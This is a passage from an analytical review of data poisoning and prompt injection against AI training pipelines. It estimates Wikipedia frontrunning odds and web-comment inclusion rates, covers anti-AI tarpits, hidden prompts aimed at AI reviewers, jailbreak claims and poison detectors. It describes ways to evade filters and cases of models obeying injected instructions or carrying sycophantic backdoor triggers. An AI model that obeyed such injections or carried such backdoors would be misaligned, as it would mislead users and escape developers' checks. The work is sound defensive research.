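The researchers estimated the second probability from 18 months of edit history, in which about 32 per cent of reversals took longer than an hour. They made no edits themselves. With the best timing, the formula gave 6.5 per cent for English Wikipedia. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, partly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots. Across the editions studied, the median was 8.2 per cent and the maximum was 25.3 per cent.

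The 6.5 per cent figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit to a typical article gets into the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could vandalise. No attacker could vandalise that much in one day, since the site would block the accounts long before that. An attacker could improve on the 6.5 per cent chance by choosing articles that few people watch or by trying again after an edit is reverted.

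### Hashes and who has adopted them

Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset compilers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture. The downloading software then recalculates the hash and discards any picture that doesn't match. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where this standard protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked it.

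One reason is that checking hashes discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, presumably often because a website had resized or compressed them. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of these pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it.

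A hash can only detect changes made to a file after the hash was calculated, so the timing matters. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images for $1,000. A hash calculated that day would have matched whatever file the new owner was serving.

The researchers contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six datasets now come with hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the program that most downloaders used. But LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional, because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which came out after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

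Publishing hashes also does little good if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset checked them.

LAION (2024) removed links to suspected images of child abuse from LAION-5B and reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the database stores a hash of each image file alongside its address. LAION also used lists of hashes from child-protection organisations to find the entries to delete, so hashes can help remove known bad files as well as detect changed ones.

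A looser fingerprint can compare whole datasets. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) uses MinHash, which estimates how much two collections overlap from short summaries of each, without access to the data itself. This could reveal that a model was trained on a dataset closely related to a compromised one. It would be poor at detecting a small attack, because adding 250 documents to a billion leaves the dataset 99.999975 per cent the same.

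### Delayed snapshots, and edits that nobody undoes

Wikipedia could make frontrunning harder by copying its articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to edit. Carlini and colleagues estimate that spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 89.5 per cent of articles from a single malicious edit, if editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold back each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent. The researchers told Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, about the weakness. Wikimedia acknowledged it, but the researchers do not report any change to its snapshots.

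Developers can filter out some malicious edits themselves. *WPTokens* (2026), a research dataset, uses the full edit history of French Wikipedia up to April 2026. Its software detects when an article has returned exactly to one of its previous 15 versions and leaves out the edits in between. This removes vandalism that editors have already undone, but it misses frontrunning edits, which are still in place when Wikipedia makes the copy. A developer could catch more of these by waiting for the next edit history and using it to correct the earlier text.

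Neither method affects an edit that follows Wikipedia's rules. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied 125 edits by Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that adds sourced material on animal welfare. One of the researchers belongs to the group. The study compared 36 of the group's passages with 36 others from the same articles by calculating how closely each passage's training gradient matched that of a question. The group's passages made up 68 per cent of the top five matches for questions about animal welfare, and 52 per cent for unrelated questions about the same companies and people.

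In another test, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 118 of the group's passages. Its perplexity on animal welfare text fell from 11.9 to 8.4, as expected after training directly on the subject. They did not check whether the edits were in any commercial training set, or compare models pretrained with and without them. The results show that a model can learn from such edits, but not how much 125 edits would affect a model trained on trillions of words.

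### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia is a tiny part of most pretraining corpora, and many other pages let strangers add text. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that content an attacker tries to place on a page ends up in the finished training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{injectable})\times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{injectable})\times P(\text{not filtered}\mid\text{captured}).$$

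A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. To estimate how many pages are injectable, researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment software and found signs of it on 3.4 per cent. To avoid spamming real websites, they edited stored copies of these pages, replacing existing comments with short questions and answers. Text-extraction software kept 71.9 per cent of the new comments.

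They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, the open corpus behind recent OLMo models. Rules about matters such as length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8 per cent of pages. An English-language filter kept 40.4 per cent of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 per cent of what was left after that. Together these rates give 5.5 per cent, and removing duplicate documents made no difference. The full calculation is

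$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.00134,$$

or about 0.13 per cent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent instead, which doesn't match these figures.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would need to try $250/0.00134$, or roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have nowhere to comment, so the attacker could skip them and post about 6,300 comments, which a program could do.

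However, 250 comments contain much less text than the 250 documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and would have to try about 6.2 million pages. The estimate is also only for fluent questions and answers. Gibberish might be more likely to fail a quality filter, although a short comment has little effect on the score of a long page.

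Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, telling it which earlier versions had survived the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. This may be because the filters evaluate whole pages, so the rest of the page probably matters more than what one visitor adds.

### What the comment estimate leaves out

HALFLIFE counts a page as injectable if it has comment software, even if the site would not publish a stranger's comment. The researchers tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, set to allow anonymous comments. Real sites may require an account, hold comments for approval or delete spam. The researchers acknowledge that hidden protections could make their estimate too high.

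An appendix to the paper lists 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429, or about 23 per cent, accepted posts without an account. This count is inconsistent with the main analysis, which scanned fewer pages in total than the appendix lists as having comments. The numbers still allow a rough calculation of how much the estimate could change. The table below also assumes that one comment in ten gets past moderation and stays up until a crawler arrives, which is an invented figure.

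| Assumption | Pages to try for 250 documents | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| HALFLIFE estimate | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Only sites that need no account | 820,000 | 6,300 |
| One comment in ten stays up | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| Both | 8.2 million | 63,000 |

The estimate only partly accounts for crawl sampling. Every page in the study came from Common Crawl, so the estimate reflects the kinds of page that its crawler visits. But a new comment can enter a dataset only if a crawler revisits the page, and HALFLIFE does not model this. If crawlers revisited only half the pages in time, every number in the table would double.

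Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13 per cent with the 0.067 per cent of Dolma 3's documents that come from Wikipedia. An attacker would reach 0.13 per cent only by commenting wherever possible across the whole crawl, so the comparison reflects the maximum exposure through comments rather than the scale of a realistic attack.

The filtering figure comes from a single open pipeline. Commercial developers don't publish their filters, so their rates could be much higher or lower.

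### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Advertisements are another way to put text on other people's websites, but according to HALFLIFE, they have almost no chance of reaching a text corpus. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. They found only an empty placeholder in 92.9 per cent of the slots, because the advertisement loads when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run it.

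The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the advertisements now appeared, but usually in separate frames whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Readable text appeared in 5.6 per cent of slots, and all of it was either links generated by Google or stray code. The study left out sponsored articles and advertisements that a website's owner places directly, so those might still get outsiders' content into training sets.

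Poison may also have to survive rewriting by a language model. To test whether it does, the researchers inserted the four kinds of attack from Zhang, Rando and colleagues' pretraining experiments into pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What had to survive | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
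| Repeating earlier instructions | Exact repetition after the trigger | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak backdoor | Trigger | 6.7% |
| False or biased claim | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers in the jailbreak examples survived in 70.0 per cent of cases, but usually without the trigger. A model trained on the resulting data might learn some harmful content but would be unlikely to learn the backdoor.

Rewriting therefore protects most against the gibberish attack, for which 250 documents were enough. If gibberish passed the earlier stages as often as ordinary comments, an attacker would have to try about 15 million pages to get 250 intact examples into a fully rewritten corpus. For a biased claim, rewriting would raise the number only from 190,000 to about 280,000. A developer who also trains on the original pages would lose much of this protection.

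### Hostile pages that crawlers collected

Some website owners already use tools that serve misleading text to AI crawlers, which lets researchers follow real pages instead of simulated ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the output of these tools in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Poison Fountain produces plausible text and code with deliberate errors, while Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. The owners control these sites, so the results apply to people who publish their own pages, not to people who comment on someone else's.

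The researchers checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had named as serving such material. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different generated documents from three of them. It stored none from the other five, for reasons that included a block on AI crawlers, text that appeared only in a browser, and a limit on the number of requests. The three addresses with stored documents all belonged to the tools' developers, so they may not represent ordinary users.

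To see whether these pages reach a finished corpus, the researchers searched part of FineWeb, a public dataset made from Common Crawl. The source crawls for that part contained 36 Nepenthes pages, and the researchers' copy of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0 per cent of such pages. At that rate, about one page should have survived, and they found exactly one among more than 443 million documents. The test is small, but it supports estimating inclusion by following pages through each stage.

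The pipelines treated the same material very differently. The table gives the share of documents that passed each one.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text did better than unfiltered pages in FineWeb and C4 partly because it is in English, while only 28.1 per cent of the unfiltered sample was. The survival rate was 0.1 per cent in one pipeline and 50.8 per cent in another, so one pipeline's rate is a poor guide to another's. If the last factor in the HALFLIFE calculation varied as much, the attacker's task could be several hundred times harder with one developer than with another.

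None of the filters removed text for being wrong. Many of Poison Fountain's documents failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, but that rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built their own tarpit pages out of meaningless text. FineWeb's filters accepted 91.9 per cent of them, but only 16.4 per cent without the punctuation at the end of paragraphs.

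### Code repositories

Code filters were even less of an obstacle. The pipeline for StarCoder2, an open code model, checks whether a file looks like proper code but not whether it works. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through it, 93.6 per cent passed, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Human reviewers had found errors in 66.5 per cent of a sample of Poison Fountain's code, and filtering lowered that share only to 65.2 per cent.

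These files came directly from Poison Fountain, so the experiment assumes that somebody would first upload them to a public repository. It measures their survival after collection, but not how likely a developer is to collect them.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) measured an earlier step, how often people place hidden text for AI models in repositories. The study covered the introductory files of the two million most-starred GitHub repositories. Manual review confirmed such text in 107 repositories, but only four contained an attack, a rate of two per million repositories studied. The study did not test whether any of these files entered a training set. Its results may also not apply to less popular repositories, because an attacker can create a new one without anyone's approval.

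## Cases observed outside the laboratory

A report that somebody has poisoned an AI model usually combines four claims: someone placed the content, a developer trained on it, the training changed the model, and the change caused harm. Outsiders can often check the first claim, since the content is public, but rarely the second, because most developers of large models keep their training data private. Even if a chatbot repeats the content word for word, it may have found the text through a web search rather than learned it in training.

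### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites, unconnected with the Russian newspaper of the same name. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts their output at about 3.6 million articles.

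In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Its researchers called this "LLM grooming". The network's content certainly exists, but its purpose is inferred, and *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the intent only as potential.

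In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They asked about 15 false stories that the Moscow-based network had spread. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

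Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure a month later. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute.

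Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard, based three on claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and wrote five about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda's stories. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard lists answers that debunked a claim separately, but without the scoring rules outsiders cannot tell how many answers it misclassified.

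In the same study, the researchers instead attribute the citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web on such a topic finds whatever other sources have published about it. Fourteen of the 34 citations came in response to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in response to the obscure ones, while the three widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers.

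Data voids and deliberate grooming can occur together. No genuine page discusses Lower Tansy's record marrow, so an attacker who invents the story both creates the void and fills it. An attack should work best where there is little genuine text to compete with, so the pattern of citations doesn't count strongly against grooming. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes a related process in which false stories pass through so many fringe outlets that they eventually appear in search results.

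Neither explanation settles whether any model was trained on Pravda's articles. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network is infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found the articles by searching. A link to a Pravda page is good evidence of a search, because a claim learned in training would normally appear without a link. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, which leaves 17 false answers without one. Those 17 could reflect training data, other websites or invention. About two thirds of all the false answers came from Gemini, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot.

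An auditor could separate the effects of training from those of search by asking the same questions with search switched off, or by asking about stories that first appeared after the model's training ended. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots to see what the public would see, so their results combine both effects.

They also think few people would see these answers in normal use, because a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies has the usage data to check it. The audits show that chatbots gave false answers to testers, but they don't measure how many members of the public received or believed them.

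### Instructions to AI reviewers in research papers

Some peer reviewers now use language models to help them, and some authors have tried to exploit this by hiding instructions to the model in their papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 arXiv preprints with such instructions, written in white text or tiny type that a human reader would miss. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three dictated an outline for the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention.

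Lin treats 18 as a minimum because authors could include the instructions in the version they send to a conference, which the public never sees, and delete them before posting the paper online. The same searches found no such instructions on four other preprint sites or in published, peer-reviewed papers. Many of the instructions had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

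When the story became public, one author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe because the instructions in these papers would all have helped their authors. A trap needs only a harmless instruction that reveals the reviewer used a model, such as an order to review a different paper.

The evidence on whether such instructions work is mixed. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of an instruction from a real paper, in which the model discussed the paper's weaknesses despite being told not to. Its review was positive, but so was the one it gave without the instruction. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. *The Emerging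 AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable while others are much more resistant.

It also describes a method that needs no hidden text, so a program that searches for white text would miss it. Researchers raised the scores AI reviewers gave a paper by rewording the abstract without changing its meaning.

Instructions aimed at AI reviewers act at test time, so they can affect a review even if no model has trained on them. Lin shows that authors placed such instructions in papers, but does not show that any paper was accepted because of them. For an AI developer, the closest parallel is a model that grades or filters training data, since it also judges text whose authors want a good score.

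### Instructions to AI systems in web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Using a mix of grouping and manual review, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million searched.

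Site operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the injections, and third parties who supplied content such as job advertisements had placed 17.6 per cent. Visitors' comments accounted for the other 1.8 per cent, on 127 pages. Injections can therefore be planted through comments, the route that Graf and colleagues measured, but few people seem to use it for instructions of this kind.

The researchers added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected servers, then sorted the combined set by aim. One injection can have several aims, so it may be counted more than once.

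| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output junk | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override the system's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Much of this is self-defence or mischief. A typical instruction is for any AI system to return random numbers. Another is to include a certain word in a form so that the site's owner can recognise automated applicants. The 157 attempts to inject commands, such as one to delete a database, are more worrying, but they make up about 1 per cent of the total.

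About 70 per cent of the injections were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as code comments and the headers a server sends with a page. Software that extracts a page's readable text would normally discard these, so most of them would probably never enter a text corpus. Instructions hidden by styling, such as white text on a white background, become ordinary text once the styling is removed.

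Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow injected instructions. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, presenting each page in four formats. Models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of runs on plain text and 1.1 per cent on the page's HTML code, possibly because the code shows that the instruction was hidden. Small models followed injections most often, in 8 per cent of plain-text runs. In six cases a model identified the attack but followed the instruction anyway. Summarising differs from filtering or rewriting training data, but many data pipelines also pass plain text to a model, so the plain-text figures are more relevant to them.

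The injections also last. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained an injection at that time. A crawler that missed such a page one month would have many more chances to collect it.

The count is a lower bound. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed unusual wording and most other languages. A site could also show its instructions only to particular AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that malicious injections in Common Crawl rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from a very small base. Its analysts found mainly pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to keep AI agents away, and few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers have published.

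### A jailbreak author's text in training data

Someone using the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreak strings for many models on GitHub. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report asking DeepSeek's R1 model, which had no internet access, to recall what Pliny had written about freeing AI models and then to free itself. By their account, R1 dropped its restrictions. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's repository and call this a real case of data poisoning.

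The repository was plausibly in the training data, since it was public and developers collect code from GitHub, but the evidence for the rest of the claim is weak. Neither author inspected the training data, and one of them is the person whose influence the article is meant to demonstrate. The request also included an instruction to break the model's rules, which may have been enough by itself. R1 might have learned about Pliny's reputation from news articles and social media posts, even if none of the repository's jailbreak strings were in its training data.

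A better test would repeat the request many times with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If the invented name worked as well, Pliny's name would not be acting as a trigger. Researchers could also test a model whose training data ended before the repository existed. With an open-data model, they could train copies with and without the repository.

In a similar episode, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics with an 11-word request, according to the technology news site The Stack. Some observers attributed this to poisoned training data, but Pliny said the model had used its search tool to find instructions that Pliny had put online months before. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed it as indirect prompt injection. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the repository containing those instructions.

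In both episodes, the person who received the forbidden output had asked for it. An attack on an unsuspecting user would succeed only if the jailbreak also worked when someone else wrote the request, for instance in a page that an agent reads.

### Protest by altered pictures and corrupted text

Some people who poison training data say so openly. Nightshade is a free program from the University of Chicago that artists can use to alter their pictures before posting them. The changes are nearly invisible, but they make an image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, represent a picture of a dog much as it would a cat. A text-to-image model that trains on enough of these pictures, still captioned "dog", starts producing cats when users ask for dogs.

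Fowl and colleagues' altered pictures worked on the same principle, but an attacker had to alter nearly the whole training set. Nightshade targets one subject at a time, and even a large image dataset may contain relatively few pictures of that subject. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a single subject in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator. Those controlled training runs don't show what artists' own pictures have done to any commercial model. Other researchers have since built LightShed, which detects Nightshade's changes and removes much of their effect. Even a good countermeasure adds some expense, though, and Nightshade's developers describe its purpose as making unlicensed pictures more expensive to train on, so that companies have a reason to pay for them.

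The faulty text and code that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran through several filters came from Poison Fountain. Futurism reported on its launch in January 2026 and described it as an attempt to sabotage AI models by getting companies' crawlers to collect poisoned data. Its members reportedly work for large American AI companies, but this claim relies on a source who spoke to The Register.

In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion thread on a programmers' forum, supporters gave several reasons for the project. One compared it to copy protection, with genuine data for companies that pay and poisoned data for companies that take it without paying. Another commenter replied that the project's own page reads instead as a declaration that AI is a threat and that people should resist it. A third argued that making AI worse for a while would give people that much more time to stop it. The main objection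 was practical. One participant saw no way for poisoned pages to make the leading developers give up.

Operators of ordinary websites are often more immediately concerned about the load that AI crawlers put on their sites. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes crawlers that request so many pages that they sometimes make a site unusable, as a denial-of-service attack would. The makers of iocaine, which feeds these crawlers nonsense, hope to make scraping unprofitable. This could work to some extent without changing a model, because downloading nonsense takes up a crawler's time even if a filter later deletes it.

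Changing a frontier model would be much harder. The finding that 250 documents are enough applies to teaching a model to respond to a specific phrase, as Anthropic's summary of that research explains. Poison Fountain's errors have no common trigger and are supposed to make a model worse in general. In the theory and experiments of Halder and colleagues, that kind of damage depends on the poison rate, so a protest movement would have to produce a noticeable share of the world's training text. The one Nepenthes page that researchers found among 443 million FineWeb documents is a far smaller share.

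Protesters also can't choose whose model they damage, because filters vary widely in how much of Poison Fountain's text they remove. The poison may do very little harm to a company with strong filters and more to a university group that uses an old public corpus. If it did work, it would first hurt users who copied faulty code or believed a false statement. Supporters might answer that such errors would teach people not to trust language models, which at least one participant in the thread wanted.

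### Why a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

The cases differ in how far the evidence goes.

| Case | Placed | Trained on | Model changed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Yes | Unknown | Not shown | False answers to auditors' questions |
| Instructions in papers | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Worked in some experiments, with no real acceptance traced to them |
| Instructions in web pages | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Models obeyed a small share in tests |
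| Pliny's repository and R1 | Yes | Plausible | Not shown | Forbidden output for a user who wanted it |
| Nightshade | Yes | In its developers' tests | In those tests | Not shown for a commercial model |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Unknown | Not shown | Not shown |

None of these cases confirms that somebody has poisoned a deployed frontier model. The lack of a confirmed case offers little reassurance, because a successful backdoor is designed to stay hidden. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that agrees with a user's wrong answer whenever a short phrase comes before the question. Without the phrase, the model is right about 88 per cent of the time, as it was before the poisoning, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to trigger the behaviour.

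An investigator who found strange behaviour would still have to trace it to particular documents, and an outsider who cannot see the training data will usually get no further than Figueroa and Pliny did. A developer could get further but might not want to announce the result. There may also be no strange behaviour to find yet, because the attacker is saving the trigger for later.

A small calculation shows how little silence may mean. If attackers have succeeded $k$ times and each success independently has a probability $d$ of becoming public knowledge, the chance that the public knows of none is

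$$(1-d)^k .$$

If ten attacks succeeded and each had a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, the chance that none would be exposed is about 60 per cent. Someone who had thought it equally likely that there were ten such attacks or none should, on learning that there are no confirmed cases, lower the probability of ten from 50 to about 37 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the absence of confirmed cases would be stronger evidence if exposure were more likely. At 50 per cent per attack, the chance that none of the ten would be exposed is only 1 in 1,024.

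Some attacks are easier to notice than others. Millions of people use the leading chatbots, and many would notice if one started producing gibberish or getting ordinary facts wrong. Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7, quoted in The Stack, gives Microsoft's Tay as an early example of poisoning. Users got the 2016 chatbot to make racist and Holocaust-denying statements, and Microsoft soon withdrew it. The absence of similar scandals is therefore fairly good evidence against crude, widespread sabotage of today's models. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that inserts a flaw into code written for one customer, or a slight preference for one company's products, because even the victims might take these for ordinary mistakes.

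## Screening incoming data: tests of detectors and the rules proposed

Developers have good reason to look for poison before training, because they might never notice a backdoor after release. A detector scores each item by how suspicious it looks, and the developer removes the items that score above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random poisoned item higher than a random clean one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

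### Rules and perplexity filters

The detectors that need the least computing power count things such as repeated lines, odd symbols or words on a list. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a word list to remove text about biological threats from a pretraining corpus. Documents with no more than two listed terms, 91.58 per cent of the total, passed without further checks. The rest went through a slower check, which included a classifier trained on examples labelled by experts. The method relies on people using a dangerous subject's vocabulary when they write about it. Poisoned documents need not share any vocabulary, because the attacker can choose any trigger and payload.

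Rules work better against hidden text, where the defender can compare what a file contains with what a reader would see. *PhantomLint* (2025) uses text recognition to look for hidden instructions in documents. On 3,257 papers accepted by ICML, a machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false, a false-alarm rate of about 0.092 per cent. ICML's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them from the public versions or the detector missed them. The test therefore gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but little evidence of how often the detector catches hidden instructions.

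An attacker who knows a rule can often evade it by rewording the text. *TRIS* (2026) protects systems that look up documents before answering, and one of its filters rejects a document whose opening words closely match the user's question. Such an opening helps a planted page rank highly in the search. For example, a page about Lower Tansy might fail the check if it began "What is the largest marrow ever grown?" and a user asked that question. In the paper's test of an attacker who adapts, a page with a paraphrased opening kept almost the same search rank but fell below the filter's threshold, so the other two filters had to catch it.

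Perplexity filters look for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

so a run of random tokens gets a very high value. This suits the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, whose documents each contained hundreds of random tokens. A related method also works well against some attacks on retrieval systems, in which an attacker picks odd words to push a page up the rankings. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) masks a document's key words and checks how probable a language model finds them. It consistently filtered out more than 90 per cent of poisoned documents.

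*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies backdoors hidden in benchmarks and in training data offered as a way to raise a model's benchmark scores. The perplexity filter it tests, set to flag at most 5 per cent of clean examples, fails to detect fluent poison.

| Benchmark | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Poison detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
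| MMLU (general knowledge) | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval Sentiment | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

The poisoned examples looked more normal than the clean ones, which is why every AUROC is below 0.5. The researchers also tried the high-loss filter that had caught much of Wan and colleagues' poison. Its AUROC was 0.029 for MMLU and 0.000 for the other two, probably because the model that calculated the losses had already learned the poison in two rounds of training.

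An AUROC near zero is still informative, because removing the examples with the lowest losses instead would give an AUROC of 0.971 or higher and catch nearly all of this poison. But a developer has to choose whether to remove high-loss or low-loss examples before knowing the attack, and an attacker who expected a low-perplexity filter could add a few clumsy phrases to raise the poison's perplexity. If the developer removed both extremes, the attacker could still aim for the middle range.

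Fluent poison is also hard to detect in web text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that planted snippets had lower perplexity than ordinary posts, with no AUROC above 0.68. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore discard honest posts and keep the planted ones.

### Classifiers and model-based review

A trained classifier can combine many signals, but it needs labelled examples of poison. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* points out that no such dataset exists for the planted posts it studied, and that a classifier would always lag behind attackers as their methods changed. Such a classifier would also discard honest discussions that mention a product.

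Anomaly detectors learn what normal text looks like, so they do not need labelled examples of poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them on fine-tuning examples from a crowd of contributors, some of whom wanted the model to leak private data. The researchers also had a language model judge each example for qualities such as relevance, safety and respect for confidentiality. Most of the set-ups found no poisoned examples. The poisoned examples were ordinary questions and answers on the right subject, with no harmful wording.

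Even a language model that has been told about an attack can miss it, as Draganov and colleagues found with their informed judge. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the same four criteria that human reviewers had used to find errors in Poison Fountain's output. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the three human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

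Using a model to review a whole corpus also takes a lot of computation. By a common estimate, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads and six for each token it trains on. A reviewer as large as the model in training would therefore add about a third to the computation needed for pretraining, and one a tenth of that size would add about 3 per cent. A developer could reduce the computation by reviewing only documents flagged by a less demanding filter, but the review would then miss any poison that the filter did not flag.

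### Looking inside a trained model

Other detectors use a model's internal activity. A network turns each item $x$ into a long list of numbers, its representation $h(x)$. Poisoned items that teach the same backdoor may lie close together and away from the rest. One way to find them is to calculate the average representation $\mu$ and the direction $v$ in which representations vary most, then score each item by

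$$s(x)=\big(v\cdot(h(x)-\mu)\big)^2 .$$

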